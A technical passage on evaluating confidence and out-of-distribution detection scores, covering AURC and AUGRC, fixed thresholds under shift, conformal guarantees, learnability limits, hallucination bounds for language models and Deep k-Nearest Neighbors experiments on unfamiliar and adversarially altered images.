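AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common bad cases are, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 80 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only 14% of its 575 flags are correct. That share would be higher on a test set with a larger proportion of OOD inputs.

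| OOD inputs among 10,000 | OOD inputs flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

The last row applies to a test with equal numbers of ordinary and OOD images, while the first may apply to a deployed system. Reviewers who find that six in seven warnings are false may stop reading them. Some of the 495 flags on ordinary inputs could still be useful, because the model also misclassifies some ordinary inputs. To find out how many, the tester has to check whether the flagged outputs are correct, as well as where the inputs came from.

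### Averaging over all thresholds

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the whole curve in one number. The tester sorts *n* outputs from most to least confident, computes the error rate *R*ₖ among the top *k*, and averages over every *k*:

AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*

A lower AURC is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses this formula for language models and describes AURC as a popular summary. Jaeger and colleagues recommended it as the main measure of failure detection because it reflects both the model's accuracy and how well the score ranks its outputs.

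Two years later, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), written by some of the same researchers, argued for a replacement based on generalized risk. Generalized risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of inputs, so a system with 80% coverage and a selective risk of 5% has a generalized risk of 4%. The proposed metric is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which is the average generalized risk over all coverages. It lies between 0 and ½, and lower is better.

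AUGRC depends only on accuracy, written acc, and failure AUROC. To see why, draw two outputs at random, X and Y, and set the threshold at Y's score. Since Y is random, the resulting coverage is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. AUGRC is therefore the probability that X is wrong and scores higher than Y. This can happen in two ways:

- Both outputs are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − acc)², and X has the higher score, which happens half the time. This contributes ½(1 − acc)².
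- X is wrong and Y is correct, which has a probability of acc · (1 − acc), and the wrong output has the higher score, which has a probability of 1 − failure AUROC. This contributes (1 − failure AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc).

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Traub and colleagues obtain the same formula by integration. They also describe AUGRC as the probability that, of two random outputs, both are wrong or only the higher-scoring one is wrong. That probability is twice the AUGRC, because either output may be the higher-scoring wrong one.

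When the ranking is perfect, only the last term of the formula remains. Random scores have a failure AUROC of ½, which makes AUGRC half the error rate. Raising either accuracy or failure AUROC while the other stays the same always lowers AUGRC. In the earlier example of the model with 100 extra errors, AUGRC worsens from 0.032 to 0.044, even though failure AUROC improves.

### An example with ten outputs

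Suppose a model produces ten outputs, ranked from most confident (1) to least confident (10), and two are wrong. If the errors are at ranks 3 and 10, two correct outputs score above the first error and all eight score above the second. The correct output therefore scores higher in 10 of the 16 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong output, so failure AUROC is 10/16 = 0.625. If the errors are at ranks 6 and 7, five correct outputs score above each, so failure AUROC is again 0.625. Accuracy is 0.8 in both cases, so AUGRC is also the same, at 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2² = 0.08.

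AURC differs between the two. With errors at ranks 3 and 10, the error rates at the ten coverages are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10, which average 0.153. With errors at ranks 6 and 7, the rates are 0 at the first five coverages and then 1/6, 2/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 2/10, which average 0.112. The table shows two more cases.

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AUGRC | AURC |
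| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 10 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.080 | 0.153 |
| 6 and 7 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.080 | 0.112 |
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.429 | 0.165 | 0.259 |

The difference arises because AURC's penalty for an error grows faster near the top of the ranking, while AUGRC's grows evenly. Moving an error up one rank past a correct output always adds 1/*n*² to AUGRC, which is 0.01 here. In AURC, moving an error from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.1, but moving one from rank 10 to rank 9 adds only 0.011. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AURC is the ordinary error rate with a weight on each error. In a large population the weight is −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of outputs with lower or equal confidence. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle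 of the ranking and 6.9 for one that outranks 99.9% of outputs.

AURC and AUGRC values also depend on how the area is calculated. The AUGRC values above use the trapezoid rule, which draws straight lines between neighbouring points of the curve. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) notes that adding up the generalized risk at each coverage instead raises the result by the error rate divided by 2*n*, and that this can change which system looks better. In the example, it would raise the AUGRC from 0.08 to 0.09. For AURC, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the trapezoid rule from a coverage of 1/*n* to 1 and divides by the width of that range. With errors at ranks 3 and 10, this gives 0.159 instead of 0.153.

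Ties are common with DkNN, and a threshold can't separate tied outputs. Jaeger and colleagues found that one existing AURC program put them in an arbitrary order, which added considerable noise. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence and distance scores for images, avoids this by averaging over all possible orders.

### How much confident errors should count

Traub and colleagues object that AURC should not average selective risk, the error rate among accepted outputs. Selective risk is useful to a patient who knows that the system accepted the output in their case and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. But a researcher who compares methods over all thresholds wants to know what share of all inputs, including those the system rejects, lead to an accepted error. Averaging selective risk puts great weight on the few most confident outputs, because at low coverage a single error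 is a large share of the accepted outputs.

As a result, a worse system can get a better AURC. In the table, the model with errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 has a better AURC than the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10, despite its lower accuracy and lower failure AUROC. Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, where one method had higher accuracy and ranked its errors better than another but had a worse AURC. Four confident errors, out of 446 in total, produced the peaks in the better method's risk curve up to a coverage of about 27%. The images behind both methods' most confident errors were highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled in the dataset, so AURC may amplify labelling mistakes. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

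Confident errors can also deserve heavy weight because they stay among the accepted outputs even when an operator raises the threshold, so nobody reviews them. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) make this point in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. They chose excess AURC, which is the score's AURC minus that of a perfect ranking of the same outputs, because AUGRC puts less weight on the low coverages they cared about. In their data the two measures mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Excess AURC still depends on the model's error rate, so it doesn't measure ranking alone.

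The heavy weight suits a search for unsupported outputs, because the score should prevent confident errors on unfamiliar inputs. It is much less suitable for a dataset with many wrong labels. A tester can tell which case applies by checking the most confident errors, which are usually few enough to review by hand.

When the intended coverage is known, no average can replace the curve. If the two errors among the ten outputs are at ranks 3 and 10, a user who accepts the top five gets one wrong answer, and so does a user who accepts the top seven. If the errors are at ranks 6 and 7, the first user gets no wrong answers and the second gets two. AUGRC is the same for both rankings, although hardly any user would consider them equally good. *ShiftGuard* reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% alongside AURC, so readers can pick the figure that fits their use.

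In their usual form, all of these measures also count every error equally. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test of language models, proves that two systems can have the same AURC even though one puts its most serious errors much higher in the ranking. The system with the better AURC can even be the worse one once errors are weighted by how serious they are. The same problem affects any measure calculated only from the order of right and wrong outputs, including failure AUROC. Generalized risk can use a different loss for each kind of error, but then someone has to set those losses, which the risk-coverage approach was designed to avoid.

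### Streams that mix ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs

A deployed system receives ordinary inputs, some of which it misclassifies, and occasional inputs from new classes. The model with the best failure AUROC on the ordinary inputs may not also have the best OOD AUROC on a mixture of both kinds. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on CIFAR-100 and found that one was better at detecting its errors on ordinary inputs, while the other was better at detecting handwritten digits as out-of-distribution.

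They propose scoring both kinds of failure together. Every accepted new-class input counts as an error:

selective risk = (accepted ordinary errors + accepted new-class inputs) / all accepted inputs

Suppose a stream contains 900 ordinary inputs and 100 new-class ones. The system accepts 700 correct ordinary outputs, 30 wrong ordinary outputs and 20 outputs for new-class inputs, which all count as errors. The selective risk is 50/750, or 6.7%, compared with 30/730, or 4.1%, for the ordinary inputs alone. Li, Sha and colleagues define coverage as the share of ordinary inputs that the system accepts, which is 81% here. Under the usual definition, the share of all inputs accepted, it is 75%. A report has to state which definition it uses. It also has to state the mix of inputs, because changing the number of new-class inputs changes the risk.

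Under covariate shift some answers are still right, so the tester checks each accepted output and counts only the wrong ones.

Li, Sha and colleagues also let the system use two scores with separate thresholds, one for recognizing OOD inputs and one for detecting ordinary errors. The system accepts an output only if it passes both. For each coverage they report the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves, so the result is never worse than with a single score. This figure is optimistic because the tester already knows the correct answers when choosing the thresholds.

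In a smaller experiment, thresholds were chosen on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, then applied to CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of accepted outputs that are correct with the share of ordinary inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. Using two scores together achieved an F1 of 26.0 out of 100 with the transferred thresholds, compared with 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the test images themselves. The best threshold for softmax confidence was 0.927 on the first mixture and 0.371 on the second. After the transfer, using two scores still beat the best single score, but only by 1.1 points.

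### Fixed thresholds under shift

AUROC, AURC and AUGRC use only the order of scores within the test set. If blur lowered every score by the same amount without changing which outputs were right, all three would stay the same. But a deployed system with a fixed threshold would reject many more inputs. Good ranking under shift therefore doesn't show that a threshold chosen on ordinary data will still work.

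Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of ordinary inputs and 2% of the accepted outputs are wrong. The system then receives 10,000 inputs, including 1,000 from new classes, which it always gets wrong. It accepts 8,100 of the ordinary inputs and makes 162 errors on them. If the score is no lower on new-class inputs, the system also accepts 900 of those. Coverage is still 90%, but the selective risk is 1,062/9,000, or 11.8%. If the score is lower and the system accepts only 500 new-class inputs, coverage falls to 86% and the risk is 7.7%. An operator without correct labels can measure only coverage, which doesn't change in the higher-risk case.

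Jaeger and colleagues applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to CIFAR-100 with a maximum error rate of 15%. The thresholds kept the error rate close to or below 15% on ordinary test images, but the rate exceeded 15% as the researchers corrupted the images more heavily.

Coverage can drift even when operators keep adjusting the threshold. Herzog and colleagues simulated a malware scanner that could send about 400 apps a month to human analysts. Each month they set the threshold from the previous six months' scores, without labels. The monthly target of about 400 apps averaged 11.7% of incoming apps, but the share actually sent averaged between 8.9% and 23.6% across 16 combinations of classifier and score. Two combinations made identical predictions and differed only in the score. The scanner sent 23.6% of apps to analysts with softmax confidence and 12.7% with a score based on distance from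 the training data.

To predict performance in use, evaluators should choose the threshold on ordinary data, leave it unchanged, and report coverage and selective risk separately for each kind of shift.

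## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee

A test measures a score only on the inputs tested, while a theorem can also cover untested inputs that meet its assumptions. The best-known guarantee for credibility scores assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data, so it limits false alarms on ordinary inputs but does not ensure that the score will flag unfamiliar ones.

### The conformal guarantee

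The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. For any α between 0 and 1, the probability that the true label's p-value is α or less is then at most α. This is because, with *n* calibration examples, the new input's score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks, and at most α(*n* + 1) of those ranks give a p-value of α or less, with ties only reducing that number.

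With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the new score must be among the 50 largest of the 1,000 scores for its p-value to be at most 0.05. The proof does not depend on the quality of the classifier or the nonconformity score. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely badly, although a poor score makes the results uninformative.

Credibility is the largest p-value of any label, so it is never lower than the true label's p-value. A system that flags every output with a credibility of 5% or less therefore flags at most 5% of ordinary inputs on average.

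### Why unfamiliar inputs can escape

The proof fails for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input because the input isn't exchangeable with the calibration examples. If the input comes from a new class, there is also no true-label p-value for the guarantee to limit.

Suppose a classifier labels chest scans "healthy" or "pneumonia", and its nonconformity score depends only on the left lung. A new disease affects only the right lung. If these patients' left lungs are like those of ordinary patients, their scans have the same distribution of scores as ordinary scans. The system flags at most about 50 of every 1,000 scans showing the new disease and accepts the rest, although neither label is right. More calibration scans from ordinary patients would not change this.

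The guarantee doesn't restrict how often unfamiliar inputs get higher nonconformity scores than ordinary ones, so it doesn't determine how many of them a system catches. A system can even flag unfamiliar inputs less often than ordinary ones. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), for example, gives an airplane photograph full credibility if all its neighbours are cats.

### Whether OOD detection is learnable

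A better score would detect the new lung disease, but no score detects every OOD input. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extended from a 2022 conference paper) examines when an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs without seeing any during training. The algorithm receives labelled examples from an ordinary source, then must classify new inputs from that source and reject OOD ones, without knowing how common OOD inputs are.

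The algorithm must work for a set of possible pairs, each consisting of an ordinary source and an OOD source. Detection is learnable for that set if one algorithm can get as close as desired to the lowest error its class of classifiers allows, and the same number of training examples is enough for every pair.

Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable for the set of all pairs of ordinary and OOD sources. The two sources in a pair may produce some of the same inputs, such as a particular blurry photograph. Accepting the photograph gives the lowest error if nearly all inputs are ordinary, but rejecting it does if nearly all are OOD. The training data looks the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

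Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for OOD AUROC, even though it doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose the ordinary source produces images A and B equally often, and a detector scores A higher than B. Its OOD AUROC is 0.75 if the OOD source produces only B, but 0.25 if it produces only A. Reversing the scores swaps the two results, and nothing in the training data favors either order.

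OOD detection may not be learnable even when the sources do not overlap. In ordinary supervised learning, more data normally leads to a nearly optimal classifier if the class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures a class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can divide into two groups in every possible way. Fang and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension does not make OOD detection learnable for every non-overlapping pair of sources. Their result assumes that, for any input, the class contains a classifier that rejects it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier in the class can accept.

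Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved a stronger result, that detection is not learnable even when the algorithm can use any classifier and as many examples as it needs, with no common limit for all pairs of ordinary and OOD distributions. To see why, suppose ordinary inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 that never fall in one tiny gap, and all OOD inputs fall in that gap. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its numbers, and the real one may be narrower than all of them. A detector that rejects every number it hasn't seen will reject nearly all ordinary inputs, while one that fills in the gaps will accept the OOD inputs.

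They also found that if half of the inputs are OOD, no algorithm can keep its expected error below 25% for every non-overlapping pair. Random guessing has an error of 50%.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri then added assumptions to find out which ones make detection learnable. All the cases in the table also assume that the two sources don't overlap.

| Added assumption | Can an algorithm learn detection? | Is one number of examples enough for all pairs? |
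| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No |
| OOD inputs are more than a known distance from ordinary ones | Yes | Yes, if ordinary inputs lie in a region of known size |
| The density of ordinary inputs, or of OOD inputs, changes smoothly within known limits | Yes | Yes, if ordinary inputs lie in a region of known size |
| Ordinary inputs fill a convex region, which has no holes or dents | Only in one dimension | Only in one dimension |
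| Ordinary inputs fill a convex region and don't concentrate on its edge | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If the minimum distance between OOD and ordinary inputs is known, an algorithm can accept inputs within that distance of a training example and reject all others. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ordinary inputs as the training set grows. But accepting every ordinary input can require an enormous number of examples. If ordinary inputs fill a line one unit long and the minimum distance is 0.1, five well-placed examples cover the line. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of the same length takes more than 3.9 billion.

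Many practical detectors measure distances between a network's representations, where the classes may be better separated than in the raw images. The theorem applies to these detectors only if the network keeps OOD inputs away from ordinary ones. It doesn't apply to DkNN's credibility, because DkNN ignores distances.

Fang and colleagues also consider the case where only a limited number of ordinary sources are possible. Detection is then learnable exactly when each ordinary source has a single classifier that can be nearly optimal both on ordinary inputs and on every OOD source that might accompany them. They conclude that researchers should not expect an algorithm that works in every case.

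### What this means for test sets

Good results on some OOD sources imply nothing about other sources without an assumption that links them. In the example with images A and B, a tester who used only B would measure an OOD AUROC of 0.75. Testing more copies of B would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal that the AUROC for A is 0.25.

One useful assumption for linking test results to deployment is that the OOD inputs in deployment will be a mixture of the tested sources, in unknown proportions. A detector's OOD AUROC on a mixture is the weighted average of its values on the separate sources. If those values are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, every mixture has an OOD AUROC between 0.70 and 0.95. The share of OOD inputs that pass a fixed threshold is bounded in the same way. This is a reason to report the result for the worst source as well as the average, but neither figure gives any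 information about a source outside the mixture.

### Abstention with unlabelled test inputs

*Learning When to Stop* (2026), which deals with sequences of decisions, describes two ways to obtain a guarantee under arbitrary shift: making assumptions about the data or allowing the system to abstain. But the system must abstain on the right inputs. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on artificially shifted data and on tissue images from a different hospital. As covariate shift increased, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below that of an ideal ranking.

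Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, obtained a guarantee by giving the algorithm unlabelled inputs from the new source before it decides where to abstain. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works with two labels and a class of classifiers that includes the true labelling rule:

1. Choose a classifier *h* that makes no errors on the labelled training examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with *h* on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs not yet rejected.
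3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2.
4. If there is none, stop and use *h* to label whatever remains.

The true labelling rule agrees with *h* on the training examples, so if *h* were wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs, the true rule would qualify in step 2 and the algorithm would continue. When the algorithm stops, the accepted inputs that *h* mislabels make up at most a share ε of the new inputs it has seen. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so with enough training data it will reject few future inputs from the training source.

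The unlabelled inputs are essential because an attacker who finds one input that the model gets wrong but accepts can submit it repeatedly. A rule fixed in advance would keep accepting that input, but Rejectron can detect a suspicious cluster of new inputs.

For future inputs, the guarantee depends on the VC dimension *d* and on *n*, the number of training examples and also of unlabelled new inputs:

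ε = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*

With probability at least 1 − δ, the system makes errors on at most 2ε of inputs from the new source and rejects at most ε of inputs from the training source. For a VC dimension *d* of 10, δ = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000,000 inputs from each source, the limits are 6.8% for errors and 3.4% for rejections. With 100,000 inputs from each, they rise to 20% and 10%. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula gives no useful limit for them with realistic amounts of data. No algorithm can do much better in general, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the combined rate of errors and rejections must be at least a constant times √(*d*/*n*).

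The system may reject any share of inputs from the new source, even all of them. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that no algorithm can guarantee a low rejection rate on the new source, because the two sources may be very different. The rejection rate on the new source is at most the rate on the training source plus the total variation distance between the sources, which is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never overlap. If 70% of the new inputs come from the training source and 30% from elsewhere, the distance is at most 0.3. With a million inputs of each kind in the example above, the system would reject at most 33.4% of the new inputs.

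The error limit applies to generalized risk, the share of all inputs that the system answers incorrectly. Selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, can be much higher. If the limit is 2% and the system answers only 4% of new inputs, half of its answers could be wrong.

The guarantee covers covariate shift but not new classes, because it assumes that every input has one of the two labels and that the labelling rule stays the same. It is also weaker if no classifier in the hypothesis class is perfect. If the best one has an error rate of η on both sources, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below a constant times √η. For η = 1%, √η is 10%.

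### Conformal prediction with labels from the new source

A small number of labelled examples from the new source can restore the conformal guarantee. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) keep the old classifier and split the new examples into two parts. They train an audit model on one part to predict whether the old classifier will be right on a given input, and use the other part for calibration.

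The method returns a prediction set, which can contain several labels. With α = 0.1, the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%, on average over the new source. This guarantee needs no assumption about how the new source differs from the old one, but it requires future inputs to be exchangeable with the new calibration examples, so another shift would invalidate it. A class missing from the list of labels can never appear in a set.

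Prediction sets can contain the true label 90% of the time on average and still miss it for every unfamiliar input. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorized 90% of the population. Its prediction sets could meet a 90% target by containing the true label for everyone in that group and for nobody else.

They therefore developed a version that also guarantees 90% within groups defined by the audit model, such as inputs with a predicted reliability above or below 0.7. The guarantee is weaker for groups defined by the classifier's true reliability, because the audit model puts some inputs in the wrong group. If it misplaces 2% of all inputs and the unreliable group makes up 10% of the population, the guaranteed rate in that group falls from 90% to 68%.

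In one experiment, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from one hospital. They then applied it to a new source, with 90% of images from that hospital and 10% from another, using between 200 and 2,000 labelled examples. Standard conformal prediction met the 90% coverage target overall but fell well short of it on inputs where the classifier was unreliable. The audited versions came closer to the target on those inputs without making the prediction sets much larger.

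The method never abstains, but in a two-label problem, a set containing both labels gives the user no answer. The guarantee does not limit how often this happens, and it does not ensure 90% accuracy when the set has only one label. If half of the sets contain both labels and the other half contain one, a fifth of the single-label sets can be wrong and 90% of all sets will still contain the correct label.

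### Language models and rarely seen facts

Language models can produce unsupported outputs even when the input is ordinary. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate of false statements for a model that has learned to imitate its training text. The paper considers arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. In its simplified setting, each training document contains at most one such fact, all the documents are true, and the model writes without a prompt.

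Calibration here concerns how often the model produces a statement, not how confident it is that an answer is correct. A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with any given probability have that same average probability in real text. For example, if a calibrated model produces exactly 1,000 statements with a probability of 0.0001 each, those statements together make up 10% of the statements in real text. A model can meet this condition whether or not it has a good confidence score.

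The bound also uses a classic estimate of how much a sample has missed. If 200,000 of a million observed facts occurred exactly once, then about 20% of further facts from the same source will be new. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

share of false statements ≥ *M* − *C* − 3*r*/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / *n*)

Here *M* is the number of facts that occur exactly once in training divided by *n*, the number of training documents. *C* is the model's miscalibration, which ranges from 0 to 1, and *r* is an upper limit on the ratio of true to false statements among all plausible ones.

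About a fraction *M* of the statements in real text do not appear in the training data, so a calibrated model must produce unseen statements at about the same rate. Far more unseen statements are false than true, and the model cannot distinguish between them, so nearly all the unseen statements it produces are false. With *M* = 0.2, *n* = 1,000,000, *r* = 0.000001 and δ = 0.01, a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements at least 19% of the time.

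The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and Vempala construct a nearly calibrated model whose rate of false statements is at most *M*. The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules, and it is low for facts that training texts repeat. Most published articles appear in several places, for instance, so the bound doesn't explain why models invent references. The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, although a weaker version allows some variation. If people's eating habits are predictable, for example, a model can learn them and make fewer false statements about what they ate for lunch.

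A model can escape the bound by abstaining, but this makes it less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala count an empty statement as true, so a model that always abstains makes no false statements. It is badly miscalibrated in their sense, however, because real text seldom consists of abstentions. In the example with *M* = 0.2, a model could instead abstain whenever it would have produced an unseen statement. Its miscalibration would rise to about 0.2, enough to reduce the bound to zero. Further training after the imitation stage can change a model in this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) discusses how test scoring rules also affect whether models learn to abstain.

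The bound does not rule out a good confidence score either. In this setting, a score that was low for every statement absent from the training data would flag all the false statements and very few true ones. Kalai and Vempala mention evidence that a model's internal states and probabilities can reveal when its output is made up.

### Innovation without calibration

Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid false statements. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) defines a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. All training statements are true in this setting, so a model can make false statements only if it innovates. The paper also proves that the reverse is almost always true.

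Let *K* be the largest possible number of true statements and *U* the number of unseen ones. Each unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so that probability is at most *K*/*U*. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

share of false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K* / (δ*U*))

If *K*/*U* is one in a million, δ is 0.01 and the model innovates 10% of the time, it makes false statements at least 9.999% of the time, whether or not it is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala needed an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts to keep their bound from vanishing as the training set grew. Das and Srivastava don't need this assumption for their bound. More training data therefore helps only if it makes the model innovate less.

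A model that abstains instead of innovating also escapes this bound, as long as the abstention doesn't count as a new statement. If researchers apply the strict definition of innovation to exact wording, however, a correct paraphrase or a correct new calculation counts as innovation, and the assumption that nearly all unseen statements are false no longer holds.

Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple language models, which choose each word based on the few words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews and asked people and larger language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be plausible reviews was close to the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about modern language models, because such simple models often produce gibberish when they don't copy, and the judges didn't assess whether the texts were true.

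## Experiments with unfamiliar images

Researchers use experiments to find out how a particular network will score kinds of images it wasn't trained on, because no theorem predicts this. They train a network on one collection of images, run it on another, and check whether the scores fall.

### The DkNN experiments

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) bases credibility on the labels of neighbouring training images. Papernot and McDaniel tested it on three collections: MNIST (grayscale handwritten digits), SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). They took the 750 or 850 calibration images from the test data and left them out of the evaluation. Using DkNN's labels instead of the network's changed accuracy only slightly, from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

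In the reliability diagrams for ordinary test images, softmax confidence was above 0.8 for nearly every image, while credibility scores were more widely spread, especially on SVHN, where more of the images are hard to read. Papernot and McDaniel also used credibility to find labeling mistakes in the datasets, by looking for test images where DkNN gave high credibility to a label that differed from the official one. They found a 4 that MNIST labels as a 9 and a 5 that SVHN labels as a 1, along with several ambiguous digits. The same search found no wrong labels among the traffic signs.

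The MNIST network received images from NotMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in computer fonts. The SVHN network received images of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. Both networks also received their own test images rotated by 45 degrees. The traffic-sign network was not tested on unfamiliar images.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Mean softmax confidence | Mean credibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
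| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated MNIST | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated SVHN | 33% | 18% |

Papernot and McDaniel conclude that credibility is better calibrated than softmax confidence on out-of-distribution images. They say in their introduction that credibility on such images is below 10%, which is true for MNIST but not for SVHN.

### What the averages can show

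The two scores use different scales, so a lower average on unfamiliar images does not show that a score is better at separating them from ordinary ones. With ten labels, softmax confidence cannot fall below 10%, but credibility can fall to zero. Squaring every softmax confidence would lower its average on the letters without making it better at detecting them.

The average confidence is also a poor measure of how well softmax confidence separates the letters from the digits. If every letter had a confidence of 33%, nearly all of them would score below the ordinary digits, and the OOD AUROC would be close to 1. The average would also be 33% if a quarter of the letters had a confidence of 99% and the rest had 11%, but that quarter would score like ordinary digits, and the OOD AUROC would be about 0.88.

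The averages are more informative about credibility than about softmax confidence, because credibility is a rank. At most about 6% of ordinary images have a credibility of 6% or less, so an unfamiliar image with that credibility scores below at least 94% of ordinary images. The same reasoning applies at every level of credibility, so the OOD AUROC is at least about one minus the average credibility of the unfamiliar images. This gives lower limits of 0.94 for the letters, 0.91 for the rotated MNIST digits, 0.85 for CIFAR-10 and 0.82 for the rotated house numbers. Credibility therefore detected unfamiliar images in these tests. It is unclear whether it did so better than softmax confidence, because the averages set no comparable limit for softmax.

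To settle the question, a tester would compute the OOD AUROC and FPR95 of both scores on the same mixture of ordinary and unfamiliar images. Digits rotated by 45 degrees keep their labels, so the tester would also compute failure AUROC for them.

### Images altered by an attacker

Papernot and McDaniel included the traffic signs in their tests of adversarial examples. They used three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in one step; the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps; and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that fools the network. The network's accuracy on the altered signs was 12.3%, 6.5% and 3.0% respectively. DkNN raised it to 22.3%, 13.6% and 74.5%, because in the early layers many of the altered signs still had neighbours from the correct class.

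Most of the altered signs had a credibility below 0.5, while softmax confidence in the wrong label was often above 0.9 for the two gradient methods. A credibility threshold of 0.5 would catch most of the attacks, but it would also reject half of the ordinary signs if their credibility is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

An attacker who knows about DkNN can alter an image to change which neighbours DkNN finds. Papernot and McDaniel also tested this kind of attack, altering each image so that its first-layer representation moved toward that of an image from another class. This changed DkNN's label for 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images. They point out that many of the altered images had become ambiguous to people or looked like the wrong digit, so it is debatable how many of these cases count as failures.

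### Why distance matters

DkNN's more basic weakness is that its credibility score doesn't depend on how far an input is from its neighbours. The airplane whose ten neighbours are all cats gets the same credibility of 1.0 as an ordinary photograph of a cat, even if the airplane is much farther from its neighbours.

Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, base nonconformity on distance instead. Their network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and each training image gets a weight that shrinks as its distance *d* from the new image grows:

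weight = exp(−*d*²)

The nonconformity of a label is the negative of the total weight of the training images with that label. A label fits well if many of its training images are close to the input. Card and colleagues train the network to predict labels from these weights, so the same distances produce both the prediction and its credibility.

Suppose the five nearest cats account for nearly all the weight, and each is 0.5 away from the cat photograph and 1.5 away from the airplane. The total weight is then 5 × exp(−0.25) = 3.89 for the photograph and 5 × exp(−2.25) = 0.53 for the airplane. Suppose also that ten calibration images have total weights of 1.2, 2.0, 2.9, 3.3, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.7. Six of them fit their labels no better than the photograph fits the label "cat", and none fits as badly as the airplane does.

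| Image | Neighbours' labels | DkNN credibility | Total weight for "cat" | Credibility from distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | All cats | 1.0 | 3.89 | 0.6 |
| Airplane | All cats | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0 |

The predicted probability of "cat" is close to 100% for both images because it depends only on each label's share of the total weight. Distance affects credibility because the comparison with the calibration images uses the total weight itself.

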